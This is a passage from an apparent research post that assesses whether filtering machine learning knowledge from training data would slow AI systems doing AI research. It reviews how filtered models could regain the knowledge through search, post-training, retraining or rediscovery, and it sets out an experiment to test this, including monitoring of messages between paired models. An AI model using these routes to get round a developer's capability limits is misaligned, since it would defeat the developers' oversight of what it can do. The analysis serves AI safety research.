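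The strongest models can solve most short programming problems even in obscure languages. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on 80 short problems in each of four such languages, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The agents could run their programs and see the errors. GPT-5.4 at its highest setting solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, solved 11.3%. All three score within three points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing bugs in real software.

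The best agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the obscure languages instead of writing it by hand. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the Brainfuck problems instead of 64.

Describing this strategy to weaker agents barely helped them. Giving them helper code based on the stronger agents' work raised the number of Brainfuck problems solved from 12 to 64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 5 to 53 for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 4 to 7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Machine learning has a large supply of free helper code, so a filtered model that can install PyTorch would start with much of the code it needs already written.

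Looking things up is still probably a poor substitute for having learned them. The Brainfuck problems were easy, and a program gives an answer in seconds, whereas a mistake in a training run may cause no error message, only a slightly worse model several hours later. A researcher who has never heard of a technique may not think to search for it. It would also take only about 55 arXiv papers, at 18,000 tokens each, to fill a million-token prompt, while an unfiltered model may have trained on hundreds of thousands of papers.

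*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models often failed to use new information even when given all of it. Experts wrote 500 sets of unfamiliar material, such as the laws of an invented country, and tasks that depended on them. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested, solved 23.7% of the tasks. The models did worst on the tasks most like research, such as inferring a law from experimental data, solving 11.8% of them on average. These models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better. *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents* (Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty, 2025) also found that the leading models of the time had trouble learning to use software tools from demonstrations alone.

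Search would probably help a frontier model far more than it would help the small models in most filtering experiments. *SWE-Spot* (2026) similarly says that large models may be able to pick up knowledge of a particular codebase as they work, while small ones need to learn it in training. This is a problem for the proposal, because the models most worth limiting are also the best at looking things up. Extra thinking might help them further. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it searched the literature much more widely and its multiplier rose by 38%, though the confidence interval included no improvement.

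### Learning it in later training

After pretraining, developers train their models heavily on programming and other practical tasks. If some of these tasks involve machine learning, the models will learn part of what the filter removed.

The most extreme evidence comes from a model with almost no modern knowledge. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a second model of the same design trained on modern web pages. Given a few example Python functions in its prompt, the pre-1931 model could write only one-line programs or small variations on the examples.

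ricdomolm, in *talkie-web-coder*, describes fine-tuning both models on 100,000 records of AI agents working on software. The pre-1931 model then solved 4.48% of the problems in a version of SWE-bench Verified, and its twin solved 5.75%. That is about 20 and 26 problems out of 446, and the margins of error overlap.

Fine-tuning brought the two models remarkably close, given that a machine learning filter would leave a far smaller gap than removing everything written after 1930. Some later text slipped through, because the model knew a little about the Second World War, but it probably included little Python. However, both models failed about 95% of the problems, so the test could easily have missed a large difference in ability. Small models can do much better. Olmedo (2025), in *mini-coder*, trained one with 4 billion parameters on 400,000 similar records, and it solved 26.8% of SWE-bench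 Verified, compared with 4.0% for Qwen 3 4B, a general-purpose model of about the same size.

Olmedo's records came from a larger model, Qwen 3 Coder. Training on such records can pass on the larger model's knowledge, so a developer who wanted to keep machine learning knowledge out of a model would have to filter the post-training data too.

More text on a subject does not always make a model much better at it. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) reports that the gains from further pretraining on bug reports, commit messages and developers' discussions were slight, especially for recent models. But those models had probably already been trained on a lot of similar text, whereas a filtered model would have seen very little about machine learning and would have more to gain.

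### Retraining on the removed text

A developer who has the weights can also train the model on what the filter removed. The machine learning papers on arXiv alone contain roughly 15 to 30 times as much text as EleutherAI used in its longest attempt to restore biothreat knowledge.

The main doubt is whether a model can use knowledge it learns late as well as knowledge it learned alongside everything else. EleutherAI's models had not fully caught up when the attack ended. Liu and colleagues also found that knowledge editing, which adjusts a model's weights to insert particular facts, worked poorly for unfamiliar functions. But a company could put in much more effort than this and add practice on research tasks.

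### Working it out again

Even without search or further training, a filtered model could do calculus, statistics and programming. Under the main-subject rule, its training data would also include many applied papers that describe how someone trained a network. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless text that passes a filter. Basic machine learning ability probably can, because optimisation textbooks cover gradient descent, and a model that can differentiate a function and write a loop can train a small network.

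Rediscovering the rest of the field would take much longer. Researchers found many of its methods by trial and error. A model can't work out the best learning rate for a large network from mathematics alone, however clever it is. It would have to run experiments, which take chips and time.

The lack of original components in TasteVal suggests the same thing. Jaffe and Sherburn also found none in about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts. This is only weak evidence about rediscovery, because models that can draw on published methods have less need to invent their own, and the methods a filtered model would have to rediscover may be easier to find than those nobody has found yet.

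### The missing experiment

Rathi and Radford's medical experiments provide a template for testing the proposal directly. They chose medicine because they couldn't afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities. An experiment on machine learning would have the same problem, but Olmedo's result suggests that a model with a few billion parameters can do some useful work as an agent after the right training. A well-funded research group might therefore be able to afford a first version.

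1. Train three versions of each model on the same number of tokens. Leave one unfiltered, remove machine learning content from another, and remove an equal amount of unrelated technical text, such as civil engineering, from the third. The third version shows how much any loss is due to filtering in general.
2. Use several sizes, such as 1, 4 and 15 billion parameters. Train at least two copies of the smaller models, because two training runs can differ by luck.
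3. Post-train every model on the same programming tasks, with machine learning tasks removed. Then make a second set of models with those tasks included. Leave out refusal training, because a model that won't help can look like one that can't. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks.
4. Test each model without search, then with a fixed offline library of machine learning papers, manuals and code.
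5. Train each model on the removed text in stages, up to 1 million, 100 million and 10 billion tokens, and repeat the tests after each stage. Include the unfiltered models, since they might improve as well.
6. Test facts, tools and research taste separately.

| Ability | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Facts | New multiple-choice questions about machine learning |
| Tools | Writing and repairing training code |
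| Research taste | Tasks like those in TasteVal, and predicting the results of experiments |
| Abilities to keep | General programming, statistics, and data analysis in other sciences |

Predicting results is a useful test because even a small model can attempt it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and the scores of earlier experiments from the same attempts, then asked them to predict each new score. The best models' errors were about halfway between those of a naive guess and the lowest that random variation would allow. If a filtered model made much larger errors than its unfiltered twin, it would need to run more experiments to learn the same things.

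For the larger models, the researchers could use TasteVal's split between a Researcher and a Coder to find where any loss of ability occurs. They could pair a filtered Researcher with an ordinary Coder, then an ordinary Researcher with a filtered Coder. TasteVal already uses other models to monitor the messages between the two, which would help to stop an ordinary Coder from supplying the ideas that a filtered Researcher lacks.

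The experiment would need more than eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 4.8 in the split arrangement with Opus 4.8 working alone, using six attempts at each task. The ratio of the two multipliers was 1.05, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 1.67. With that much uncertainty, a filter would have to reduce the multiplier by roughly a third for its effect to be detected with confidence. Detecting a reduction of a fifth would take about four times as many tasks.

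### Which results would count

The compute multiplier can be converted into a rough delay. If the best models' multiplier keeps doubling every three months, then

delay in months ≈ 3 × log₂(unfiltered multiplier ÷ filtered multiplier)

Suppose that without search, the unfiltered model has a multiplier of 0.8 and the filtered one has 0.2. This fourfold gap corresponds to about six months of progress. If their multipliers with search are 1.2 and 0.9, the gap shrinks to just over one month. The doubling time is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months, and the trend covers less than a year.

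The proposal would look promising if the filtered model stayed at least twofold behind its twin after ordinary post-training and with full use of the library, while keeping its other skills. The twofold threshold is a judgement about how much delay would make filtering worthwhile, and the researchers should settle on a figure before they see the results. A gap that grew with model size would be especially encouraging, because the models people worry about are much larger than any in this experiment. If catching up took billions of tokens, the filter would also offer some protection against outsiders who obtained the weights, but very little against the company that trained the model.

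The strongest evidence against the proposal would be a filtered model that failed questions about machine learning but, with access to the library, did as well on research tasks as an otherwise identical unfiltered model. It would also be strong evidence against the proposal if the gap in research ability between the two models closed after ordinary training on programming, or shrank as models grew. If the filtered model lost as much ability in statistics and general programming as in research, the developer could get a similar result more cheaply by training a smaller model.

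The gap might also be large without the library and small with it. In that case, filtering could still be useful for a model that runs in a sealed system, where the developer controls every document it can read, but it would do little to slow research at a company that gives its models internet access.
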